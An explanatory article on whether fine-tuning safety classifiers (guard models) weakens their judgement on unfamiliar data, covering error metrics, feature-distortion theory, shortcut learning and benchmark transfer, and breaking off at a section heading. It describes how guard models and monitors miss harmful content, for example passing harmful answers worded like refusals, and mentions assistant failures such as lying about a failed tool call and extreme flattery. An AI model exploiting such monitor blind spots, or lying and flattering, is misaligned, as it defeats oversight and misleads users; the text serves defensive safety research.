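# Does narrow fine-tuning of safety classifiers erode their judgement on unfamiliar data?

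## What would it mean for fine-tuning to erode a safety classifier's judgement?

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to block requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for building a bomb, and to catch harmful answers. Most safety classifiers are language models. A developer takes a general model, already trained on a very large body of text, and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning usually makes the model much better at classifying examples like those in its training set. Its effect on unfamiliar material, such as a harm that nobody listed, a message in Swahili, or a rule that a different company wrote, is an open question. Fine-tuning erodes a classifier's judgement if it makes the model worse at classifying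 such material.

### Where the classifier sits

An input check scores the user's message before the chatbot answers it, and an output check scores the answer. The British government's chatbot has both. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026) describes one check that looks for jailbreaks (messages written to get round a chatbot's safeguards) in the user's question, and another that compares the drafted answer with a set of rules on matters such as personal data and political rhetoric. Each check is an additional call to a language model, with the rules written into its instructions. A prompted model is a general model that classifies by instructions alone, with no safety fine-tuning for the task. It is the obvious alternative to a fine-tuned classifier.

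The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in work done with the chip company NVIDIA, notes that some products screen only the prompt or only the response. Yet a harmless prompt to an image generator can still produce an unacceptable picture. A classifier can also check an answer while the chatbot is writing it. One version of the classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, so that the system can cut an answer short. To avoid false alarms, that version flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial.

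A safety classifier's misses let harm through, and its false alarms turn away people with legitimate questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, illustrates the second problem. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. False alarm rates also vary by subject. An Anthropic help page lists biology among the categories where its classifiers had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic charges users for requests blocked before any output in those categories, but not in others.

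### How developers build a guard model

A guard model is a safety classifier made by fine-tuning a language model. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA built one. Their base model, meaning the model before safety fine-tuning, was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant from Meta. Their policy, the written rules that define what counts as unsafe, had 12 core categories, such as violence and harassment, and 9 finer ones, such as malware and fraud. They gathered 34,248 samples, taking the prompts from existing collections and generating many of the replies with an older model that complied with many harmful requests. Twelve annotators in the United States labelled whole conversations, with at least three labels for each, and agreed about 74% of the time. An unsafe conversation may contain a safe refusal, so three language models then voted on whether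 the replies were safe. The team trained the base model to return a short verdict when given the category names and a conversation. Training took three or four passes over the data, at about fifteen minutes a pass on eight graphics processors.

Qwen3Guard uses the same method on a larger scale, with over 1.19 million labelled items and a policy of nine categories. Language models wrote many of the prompts, several Qwen models voted on the labels, and machine translation added 15 more languages. The Qwen Team also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". The pairs guard against shortcuts, surface cues (here the verb "make") that predict the label in the training data but not in general.

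Developers can choose how much of the base model fine-tuning changes. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W plus a scaled BA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same small models; full fine-tuning changed 396 million parameters, while LoRA trained about 8 million. Linear probing, the lightest of the three methods, trains only a final linear layer on the frozen model's internal features, which are the numbers the model uses to represent a text. Linear probing leaves these features unchanged, but LoRA and full fine-tuning can alter them, which makes what researchers call feature distortion possible.

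### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing.

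Plain accuracy gives no such protection, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time, close to the 93.5% scored by the classifier in the table. Alderete and colleagues make the same point about ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which 7.3% are toxic, so answering "safe" every time scores 92.7%. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of recall on unsafe items and the share of safe items correctly passed. Answering "safe" every time scores 50% on this measure.

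F1 also depends on the share of unsafe items in the test set. If the same classifier, with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, is given 10,000 prompts of which 100 are unsafe, it still catches 80 but now raises 495 false alarms. Precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24, although the classifier has not changed. A fall in F1 from one test set to another may therefore reflect only a different mix of safe and unsafe items. For this reason, *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, advises measuring a system again at the share of unsafe items it will meet in use.

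Most classifiers produce a score, such as a probability that the text is unsafe, and the developer chooses the decision threshold above which the system flags an item. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes setting the threshold so that only 1% of familiar safe conversations score above it. The mix of training labels also affects which items are flagged. When the Qwen Team doubled the share of safe examples, its model began to pass borderline items that it had previously flagged.

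A threshold that works on familiar data may fail elsewhere for two reasons. Scores may all drift upwards on a new kind of text while unsafe items still score higher than safe ones, which can be fixed by choosing a new threshold. Or the classifier may no longer reliably rank unsafe items above safe ones, in which case changing the threshold won't help. Researchers distinguish the two using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe item scores above a randomly drawn safe one. A loss of ranking is much better evidence of damaged judgement than a badly placed threshold.

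### Four ways for data to be unfamiliar

In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data and are labelled by the same rules. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ in wording, language, kind of harm or labelling rule, and a low score means something different in each case.

When the wording or source is new, the text looks different but the harm and the rule stay the same. Alderete and colleagues trained their models on Aegis 2.0 and tested them on WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic prompts that includes adversarial rewrites of both harmful and harmless requests. Translation into a new language changes the text more thoroughly but keeps its meaning. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, so any additional flags on that set are false alarms, whether the language or the quality of the translation caused them.

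Testing a guard model on a new kind of harm is harder, because released guard models are trained on so much data that outsiders can seldom be sure a given harm is new to the model. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that excluded certain assistant failures, such as lying about a failed software call and flattering the user to an extreme. They then used a language model to search samples of the training set for the excluded behaviours. The search usually reported matches in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

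The remaining case is a new rule, under which the text stays the same but the correct label changes. Annotators for Aegis 2.0 could mark an item "Needs Caution", which was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 examples that people labelled. Ghosh and colleagues counted all of these as safe. A stricter developer could count them as unsafe, which would flip 13% of the labels. Qwen3Guard's results show how much such a choice can change a score. The model has a middle label, "controversial", which the user can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from the original Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scores higher in loose mode (0.813) than in strict mode (0.688). The Qwen Team suggests that some dataset builders let borderline prompts through because they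 trust the chatbot to answer safely, while others prefer to block them.

A classifier that faithfully applies its old rule will score badly under a new one, but this should count as poor judgement only if the classifier had the new rule available, for instance because the developer had written it into the prompt. Published tests often don't make this distinction. The OOD collections that Alderete and colleagues used each have their own source and definition of unsafe, so a drop in score on any of them combines the effects of unfamiliar text and different rules.

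### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers who say that guard models generalise badly may mean any of three things:

- (a) Guard models score lower on OOD data than on in-distribution data. The difference is the generalisation gap.
- (b) A guard model scores lower on OOD data than its own base model does.
- (c) More tuning, or tuning on narrower data, makes that loss larger.

Only (b) and (c) concern erosion. Some invented F1 scores show why a generalisation gap is not enough.

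| Model | In-distribution | OOD | Generalisation gap | OOD change from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | – |
| Guard A: broad training data | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Guard B: narrow training data | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Guard C: as B, trained for longer | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.15 |

Fine-tuning improved Guard A on both kinds of data, but more on the familiar kind. Its score therefore falls by 0.15 on unfamiliar data, three times the base model's fall, but this is not erosion. Guard B scores lower than the base model on unfamiliar data, which is erosion, and Guard C's further drop is what one would expect if longer training made erosion worse. Comparing a guard with its base model on the same items also keeps the test set's difficulty and share of unsafe items the same for both.

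NVIDIA's guard model is a real counterpart of Guard A. It reached an F1 of 0.868 for prompts on its own test set, against 0.770 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.821 on WildGuardTest, both from outside its training data. Ghosh and colleagues also tested the base model with the same list of categories, and it scored only 0.706 and 0.806 on those two outside datasets. Fine-tuning had therefore raised both scores, the second only slightly. These were general English-language tests of familiar harms, so the result doesn't show what happens on less familiar data. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding test of (b) by comparing released guards with their base models on policies that differ from the usual training categories.

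Fine-tuning can erode a skill only if the base model already has it. The 400-million-parameter models that Alderete and colleagues started from had almost no skill to lose. One scored 51.5% balanced accuracy in-distribution and 50.6% on WildJailbreak, against a chance level of 50%. Full fine-tuning raised these scores to 84.6% and 69.6%, which leaves a wide generalisation gap but shows no erosion. A single error rate could easily have suggested otherwise, because the untuned model let nearly every prompt through. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts that look harmful, but it also flagged only 1.2% of the toxic prompts in the same collection. After fine-tuning, those rates were 27.1% and 92.7%.

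In the same experiment, a prompted model with 8 billion parameters outscored every fine-tuned model on WildJailbreak. This result can help someone choose a classifier, but it cannot show that fine-tuning eroded the smaller models' judgement, because none of them was fine-tuned from the larger model.

Testing (c) requires fine-tuning one base model by increasing amounts, or on progressively narrower data, and measuring OOD performance at every step. Alderete and colleagues measured in-distribution performance after 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 29,095 training examples, but measured OOD performance only after all 29,095, so we can't tell from their results whether it rose and then fell along the way. Comparing guard models from different companies is a poor substitute because the base model, policy and training data all change at once.

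## Why might fine-tuning help on familiar data and hurt on unfamiliar data?

Fine-tuning could make a guard model better on data like its training set and worse on other data through two mechanisms, feature distortion and shortcut learning. In feature distortion, fine-tuning changes the model's internal features more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The output layer adapts to the changed features, so it fits unfamiliar inputs poorly. In shortcut learning, the model comes to rely on a surface cue. Freezing the model's features prevents distortion, but the model can still learn a shortcut, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

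### Feature distortion in a simple model

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) develops its theory for a model simple enough to analyse exactly. An input x is a list of d numbers. The first layer, a pretrained matrix B, turns x into k features, with k much smaller than d. The second layer, a list of output weights v, combines the features into a prediction, v·Bx. The output weights start at zero or at random values because pretraining did not include the new task. Linear probing trains only v, while full fine-tuning trains both v and B.

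Training inputs usually vary in only some of the d possible directions. Changing B in the other directions doesn't affect the training error, so gradient descent changes the features only along the training directions. Meanwhile, the weights v adapt to the changed features. When an input points in a new direction, the model applies these adapted weights to features that fine-tuning didn't change.

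Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning's error on unfamiliar data never falls below a certain minimum during training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. To be right in the new directions, v must get close to its ideal value. But v and B change together, so if v moves far, the features also move far along the training directions, which makes the model wrong in those directions. The minimum error grows with the distance between v's starting value and its ideal one. They also proved that as the pretrained features approach perfection, probing's error on unfamiliar data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On familiar data, fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit.

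The comparison depends mainly on two conditions. First, the pretrained features must be good, meaning that one set of output weights gives nearly the right answer for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Second, the shift must be large, meaning that unfamiliar inputs vary in directions that the training inputs don't. The proofs cover linear models that predict a number, not deep networks that classify.

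### A worked example

Suppose the right answer is x1 + x2, and pretraining has produced one feature, (x1 + x2)/√2, which is perfect apart from its scale. We can write the feature as b1x1 + b2x2, where b1 and b2 both start at 1/√2, or 0.707. The model predicts v(b1x1 + b2x2), where v starts at zero. The only training input is (1, 0), for which the right answer is 1.

Probing keeps b1 and b2 fixed, so fitting the training input requires v × 0.707 = 1, which gives v = √2. At the unfamiliar input (0, 1), the model then correctly predicts √2 × 1/√2 = 1.

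Fine-tuning reduces the squared error (vb1 − 1)² by changing v and b1 together. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the rates of change are:

- dv/dt = −2(vb1 − 1)b1
- db1/dt = −2(vb1 − 1)v
- db2/dt = 0, because x2 is zero in the training input

Multiplying the rate for v by v gives the same expression as multiplying the rate for b1 by b1, so v² and b1² grow at the same speed. Therefore v² − b1² keeps its starting value, 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. Training ends when vb1 = 1. Putting v² = b1² − 1/2 into v²b1² = 1 gives b1⁴ − b1²/2 − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is b1² = (1 + √17)/4, or about 1.281. So b1 ends at about 1.132 and v at about 0.884. At (0, 1) the model predicts vb2 = 0.884 × 0.707, or about 0.62.

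| | v | b1 | b2 | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Before training | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probing | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.884 | 1.132 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods fit the training input. Fine-tuning did so partly by increasing b1, so v stopped well short of the 1.414 needed to predict 1 at (0, 1) with b2 unchanged. The prediction at (0, 1) rose from 0 to 0.62 during training without ever reaching 1, so early stopping would not have helped.

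Probing first avoids the error. Once probing has set v to √2, the training error vb1 − 1 is zero, so both rates of change are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues proved that this two-step method has no error on unfamiliar data when the pretrained features are perfect. They could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features.

A small change to the example shows why good features matter. If the pretrained feature were (x1 + 2x2)/√5, probing would set v to √5 and predict 2 at (0, 1). Fine-tuning would predict about 0.85, much closer to the right answer of 1. Fine-tuning after probing would leave the prediction at 2.

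Fine-tuning did not make the model worse in this example. At (0, 1), its prediction improved from 0 to 0.62, though probing would have improved it more. The theorem doesn't show erosion either, because it compares fine-tuning with probing, not with the untuned model. Many guard models also give their verdict in words, through the base model's existing output layer, and the base model can often classify from instructions alone. Their output weights therefore don't start out random, which should reduce the distortion by the logic of the theorem. Kumar and colleagues suggest something similar for the image model CLIP, whose final layer could start from the classifier that CLIP provides without any tuning.

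### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues then tested the prediction on deep networks with ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. For one pair, they trained the network on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. For another, they trained it on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

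| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets. The other two were designed as close copies of the originals, so the shift was small. Fine-tuning also did better on unfamiliar animal pictures, by 71% to 66%, when the researchers started from a weaker pretrained network. Both kinds of exception fit the theory's conditions, as does a test of early stopping. Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images themselves to choose when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%.

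The direct measurement of distortion supports the theory less strongly. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The unfamiliar features moved less, as predicted, but only 11% less, whereas in the linear model features in new directions do not move at all. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001.

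Other image experiments produced the opposite ranking. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of tuning a model over six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar domains, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%. This is consistent with the theory if the pretrained features were poor for the task or the shifts were small. But the theory includes no simple way to check beforehand whether a real network's features are good enough, so it is hard to use for prediction.

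### Does the theory carry over to language models?

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis by treating a network's output as approximately linear in its weights near the starting point. They found another reason why probing first protects the features. Probing makes the output weights much larger, so a small change in the features is enough to change the prediction.

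They tested this by training RoBERTa, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The other three datasets in the table were unfamiliar. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Amazon (familiar) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |

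Fine-tuning beat probing on all three unfamiliar sets, the reverse of the main image result. Probing before fine-tuning reduced how far the features moved by a factor of about seven to ten, but it raised accuracy by only about a point on two of the unfamiliar sets and not at all on the third. Differences that small are within the normal variation between training runs. If feature distortion had caused most of the errors, preventing most of the movement should have helped more.

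Later theory suggests that probing first can also fail to protect a model's existing features when the model lacks one it needs. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a small non-linear network that already has all the features it needs except one. Probing cannot add the missing feature, so it sets the weights on the old features to compensate. When fine-tuning then learns the new feature, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them. In a simulation with 20 old features and one new one, probing first delayed the distortion of the old features, but the final distortion was about as large as with full fine-tuning. Training the output layer much faster than the hidden layer almost eliminated the distortion. A guard model could have the same problem if its policy includes a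 harm that the base model's features capture badly, although nobody has shown this for a real guard.

Work on larger language models confirms that fine-tuning reshapes their features, but not in the way the linear theory describes. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that a model's representations of entities absent from the fine-tuning data moved, and that their positions relative to one another changed. Under the linear theory, features outside the training directions stay still. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a guard model, quickly adds highly specialised features. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, left the base model's features largely intact.

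Some movement away from the base model can help, however. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) penalised reward models, which score answers according to people's preferences, for this movement. A strong penalty kept the features closest to the base model's but restricted learning. A penalty one hundred times weaker allowed moderate movement and worked best. Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning is another way to seek this compromise.

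It is also uncertain whether base models have good enough features for safety classification. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B and reached F1 scores of 0.99, 0.83 and 0.84 on three safety benchmarks. The features therefore contain a lot of information about harm, but the theory also requires the same output weights to work on unfamiliar data.

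### Shortcut learning

A shortcut can make a classifier unreliable even if the pretrained features are perfect and nothing distorts them. Suppose a frozen model has two features. The harm feature is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The phrasing feature is 3 when a prompt contains a typical phrasing and 0 otherwise. In the training data, every harmful prompt has the phrasing and no harmless prompt does. The classifier should output 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones.

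If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises each in proportion to the size of its feature. They end at 0.1 for harm and 0.3 for the phrasing, which fits the training data exactly, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1. A harmful prompt without the phrasing scores 0.1, and a harmless prompt with it scores 0.9. Kumar and colleagues' results for probing don't cover such cases, because they assume the training inputs vary enough to determine the weight on every useful feature.

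*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of failure in classifiers trained on the frozen features of seven language models. Each classifier learned from one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, and scored over 98% on new examples from the same collections. On two unseen collections of harmful prompts, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points. One classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set.

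To test what the classifiers had learned, the researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, much as the Qwen Team did when it paired prompts about bombs with prompts about cakes. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased these versions, the classifiers correctly passed 83% to 100% of them, so sentence structure had evidently driven many of the verdicts.

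These numbers probably overstate the problem for guard models, which train on far more varied data. The unseen collections also contained only harmful prompts, so part of the drop may come from a badly placed threshold rather than a reduced ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, addressed both points by using 18 datasets to train classifiers on language models' frozen features, and by measuring ROC-AUC instead of accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, ROC-AUC was 0.996 on test prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on prompts from a dataset left out of training. This drop is much smaller than in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, but it does show that the classifier ranked unfamiliar prompts less accurately.

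Fomin also looked for shortcuts among the features that most influenced the verdict. Between 28% and 44% of these features counted as shortcuts because their weight shrank sharply or changed sign when one dataset was left out of training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the earlier work did not find that these shortcuts caused the gap between scores on familiar and unseen datasets. Standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training datasets did not close that gap.

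David and Fomin improved results on unseen datasets without changing the language model. They added a short instruction to classify the user's message, then read the model's features after that instruction. This raised ROC-AUC by up to about four points. The classifier ranked prompts about as well when they asked for an unexplained label of "A" or "B" as when they asked for "malicious" or "benign". Some of the apparent weakness on unfamiliar data therefore came from how the classifier read the features, not from missing information.

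### A test of shortcuts before and after fine-tuning

All these classifiers used frozen features, so the experiments show that shortcuts can arise without feature distortion, but not what fine-tuning a whole language model adds. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) compare models with and without fine-tuning, although on a different task. The models are judges that read the log of an AI agent's work and name the step at which it went wrong. The 311 logs came from an agent that plays text games, and each had 30 steps. The benchmark's builders had inserted an error at one step and then let the agent continue. By accident, the later steps recorded no reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of the 311 logs. A judge could therefore find the faulty step without understanding the error.

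Xu and Gao fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model twice each, producing four judges. On tasks outside their training data, all four scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1, working from instructions alone, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, which moved the boundary to the end of the log without moving the error. The smaller judges' scores fell by 97.7 and 99.0 points, and the larger judges' scores fell by 35.7 and 30.9.

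The added text lowered the larger model's score by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, and the prompted models' scores by at most 9, so it was not especially confusing in itself. Fine-tuning had made the judges dependent on the boundary, but they did not simply follow it to its new place. At most 8.4% of a judge's answers moved from the old boundary to the new one, and the wrong answers were scattered over the steps after the error.

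The larger judges still scored about 64% and 69% on the altered logs, more than GPT-4.1's 55%, so their fall is not clear evidence of erosion. The evidence is stronger for the smaller judges, which ended at about 1% to 2%, below the 3.3% expected from picking one of the 30 steps at random.

The same mechanism affects safety classifiers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that wording typical of a refusal can lead guard models to pass a harmful answer. They link this to training data in which refusals were almost always labelled harmless.

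If a guard model does worse than its base model on unfamiliar data, either mechanism could be responsible. One way to distinguish them is to change a suspected cue while keeping the harm the same, as Xu and Gao did with the boundary. Another is to freeze the base model and train only an output layer on the same data. If this frozen version fails on the same items, feature distortion cannot be the cause of its failures, because training did not change its features.

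## Do benchmark scores predict how a guard model does on other data?

Benchmark scores only loosely predict how a guard model does on other data. Guard models that do well on public test sets often do much worse on prompts from elsewhere, and the best model on one set may be mediocre on another. Some of these drops occur because the new data has a different share of unsafe items, harder prompts or disputable labels, rather than because the model generalises poorly. Most published comparisons leave out the base model, so they can show that a guard model does worse on unfamiliar data but not that fine-tuning eroded its judgement.

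### Earlier evidence from hate-speech detection

Researchers found this problem in hate-speech detection before guard models existed. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed studies that trained a classifier on one collection of posts and tested it on another. Most of these studies used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Leading neural networks of the time lost about 30 points or more on a new collection. Fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small pretrained language model, lost between 2 and 30 points.

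Some of the original scores were too high. One team had extracted features from the training and test posts together, which let information about the test set leak into training. Another had duplicated examples of the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets.

The loss also depended on which collections the researchers paired. In one study, classifiers trained on any of three similar collections scored above 70 on the other two, but other pairings gave about 60 or less. Another study found that posts labelled "hate speech" in some collections shared little vocabulary with those in others. Part of the loss therefore came from differences in the labelling rules.

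Training on several collections at once can raise a classifier's average score across test sets. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) combined 13 collections, with 83,230 tweets in total. Its best model averaged 70.7 macro-F1 over twelve test sets, compared with 61.0 for the same model trained on the best single collection. Mixing collections helped even without extra data. A mixed sample of 1,146 tweets gave 64.0, compared with 61.0 for a single collection of almost the same size.

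However, the combined training data included tweets from all twelve sources in the test, so these averages largely measure in-distribution performance. A set of 171 newly collected tweets was a better test of generalisation. The best model scored 59.3 on these tweets after training on one collection, 63.7 after training on everything, and 70.6 after training on the small mixed sample. The other four models in the study also did better with the small sample than with the full training data. More training may hurt performance on unfamiliar data, or the small sample may have helped because it had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, unlike the full data. Only 20 of the 171 new tweets were hateful, so misclassifying one of them lowers recall by five points.

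Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and Finetuning*, came closer to testing for erosion because they compared models with and without fine-tuning. They trained small classifiers on features from two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA and Vicuna, using one hate-speech dataset at a time, then tested each classifier on the other datasets. Fine-tuning the language model beforehand raised cross-dataset scores on five of nine datasets for LLaMA and seven of nine for Vicuna.

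The fine-tuning data contained 1,000 posts from each of the nine datasets, so the fine-tuned models were not tested on any unfamiliar dataset. Many F1 scores were also above 0.99, which reviewers found implausible for such a subjective task, and the researchers could not reproduce their own results three months later. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against erosion.

### Guard models on new prompts

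Developers of guard models report high scores on public benchmarks. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts. That average uses the better score from the model's two modes, strict and loose, on each benchmark, but a user with unlabelled prompts cannot tell which mode would score better.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether benchmark scores carry over to new prompts. He gave ten guard models 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young reported the comparison for nine of the ten models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts.

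But accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and safe prompts. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful (135 of 145), compared with about 62% of the public ones (800 of 1,300).

Young's results allow a rough estimate of this effect. Over all 1,445 prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 21.8% of the harmful ones and passed 97.3% of the safe ones. If these two rates were the same for public and new prompts, its accuracy would be:

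- Public prompts: 0.615 × 21.8% + 0.385 × 97.3% = about 51%
- New prompts: 0.931 × 21.8% + 0.069 × 97.3% = about 27%

Its actual scores were 51.1% and 24.8%, so the changed mix accounts for nearly all of the fall. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation predicts a fall from about 86% to only 83%, but its actual score fell to 33.8%. The table gives the results for all nine models, with accuracy in per cent and falls in percentage points.

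| Model | Public prompts | New prompts | Observed fall | Fall expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 2.9 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.7 | 14.2 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 15.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 3.4 |
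| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 2.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The paper's table of data sources contains an error that could affect this calculation. The safe prompts it lists add up to 610, but it gives their total as 510, and all the sources together add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. The published results fit the smaller number. With 510 safe prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B's two rates give the published overall accuracy of 48.4%, whereas 610 would give 51.6%.

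The published percentages also give narrow bounds on recall. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Only ten of the 145 were safe, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. It caught 90% or 91% of the harmful public prompts, so its recall fell by more than 50 percentage points. A different mix of safe and harmful prompts cannot explain that drop. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones, so there is no sign that its recall changed.

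A small fall in accuracy between benchmark and new prompts is useful only if the guard model is accurate on both. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by the size of this fall, and by that standard Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is the best of the nine, with a fall of 6.5 points. But random guessing would produce no fall, and Granite-Guardian classified only about half of the new prompts correctly.

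The models also ranked differently on the new prompts. The rank correlation between accuracy on the public prompts and accuracy on the new ones was only 0.1, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. The changed mix explains part of this too, because accuracy on the new prompts depends almost entirely on recall. Ranking the models by recall over all harmful prompts raises the correlation with accuracy on the new prompts to about 0.6. This figure is slightly inflated because 14% of those harmful prompts are the new ones, and nine models are too few for a precise estimate. Still, it suggests that benchmark recall gives some guidance about new prompts, while benchmark accuracy gives almost none.

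Even recall can differ a lot between two public datasets. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 models on 79,331 items. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught all the harmful items drawn from HarmBench but only 55% of those from StrongREJECT, a similar set of forbidden requests, while WildGuard caught all of them in both.

### Harder prompts and unreadable answers

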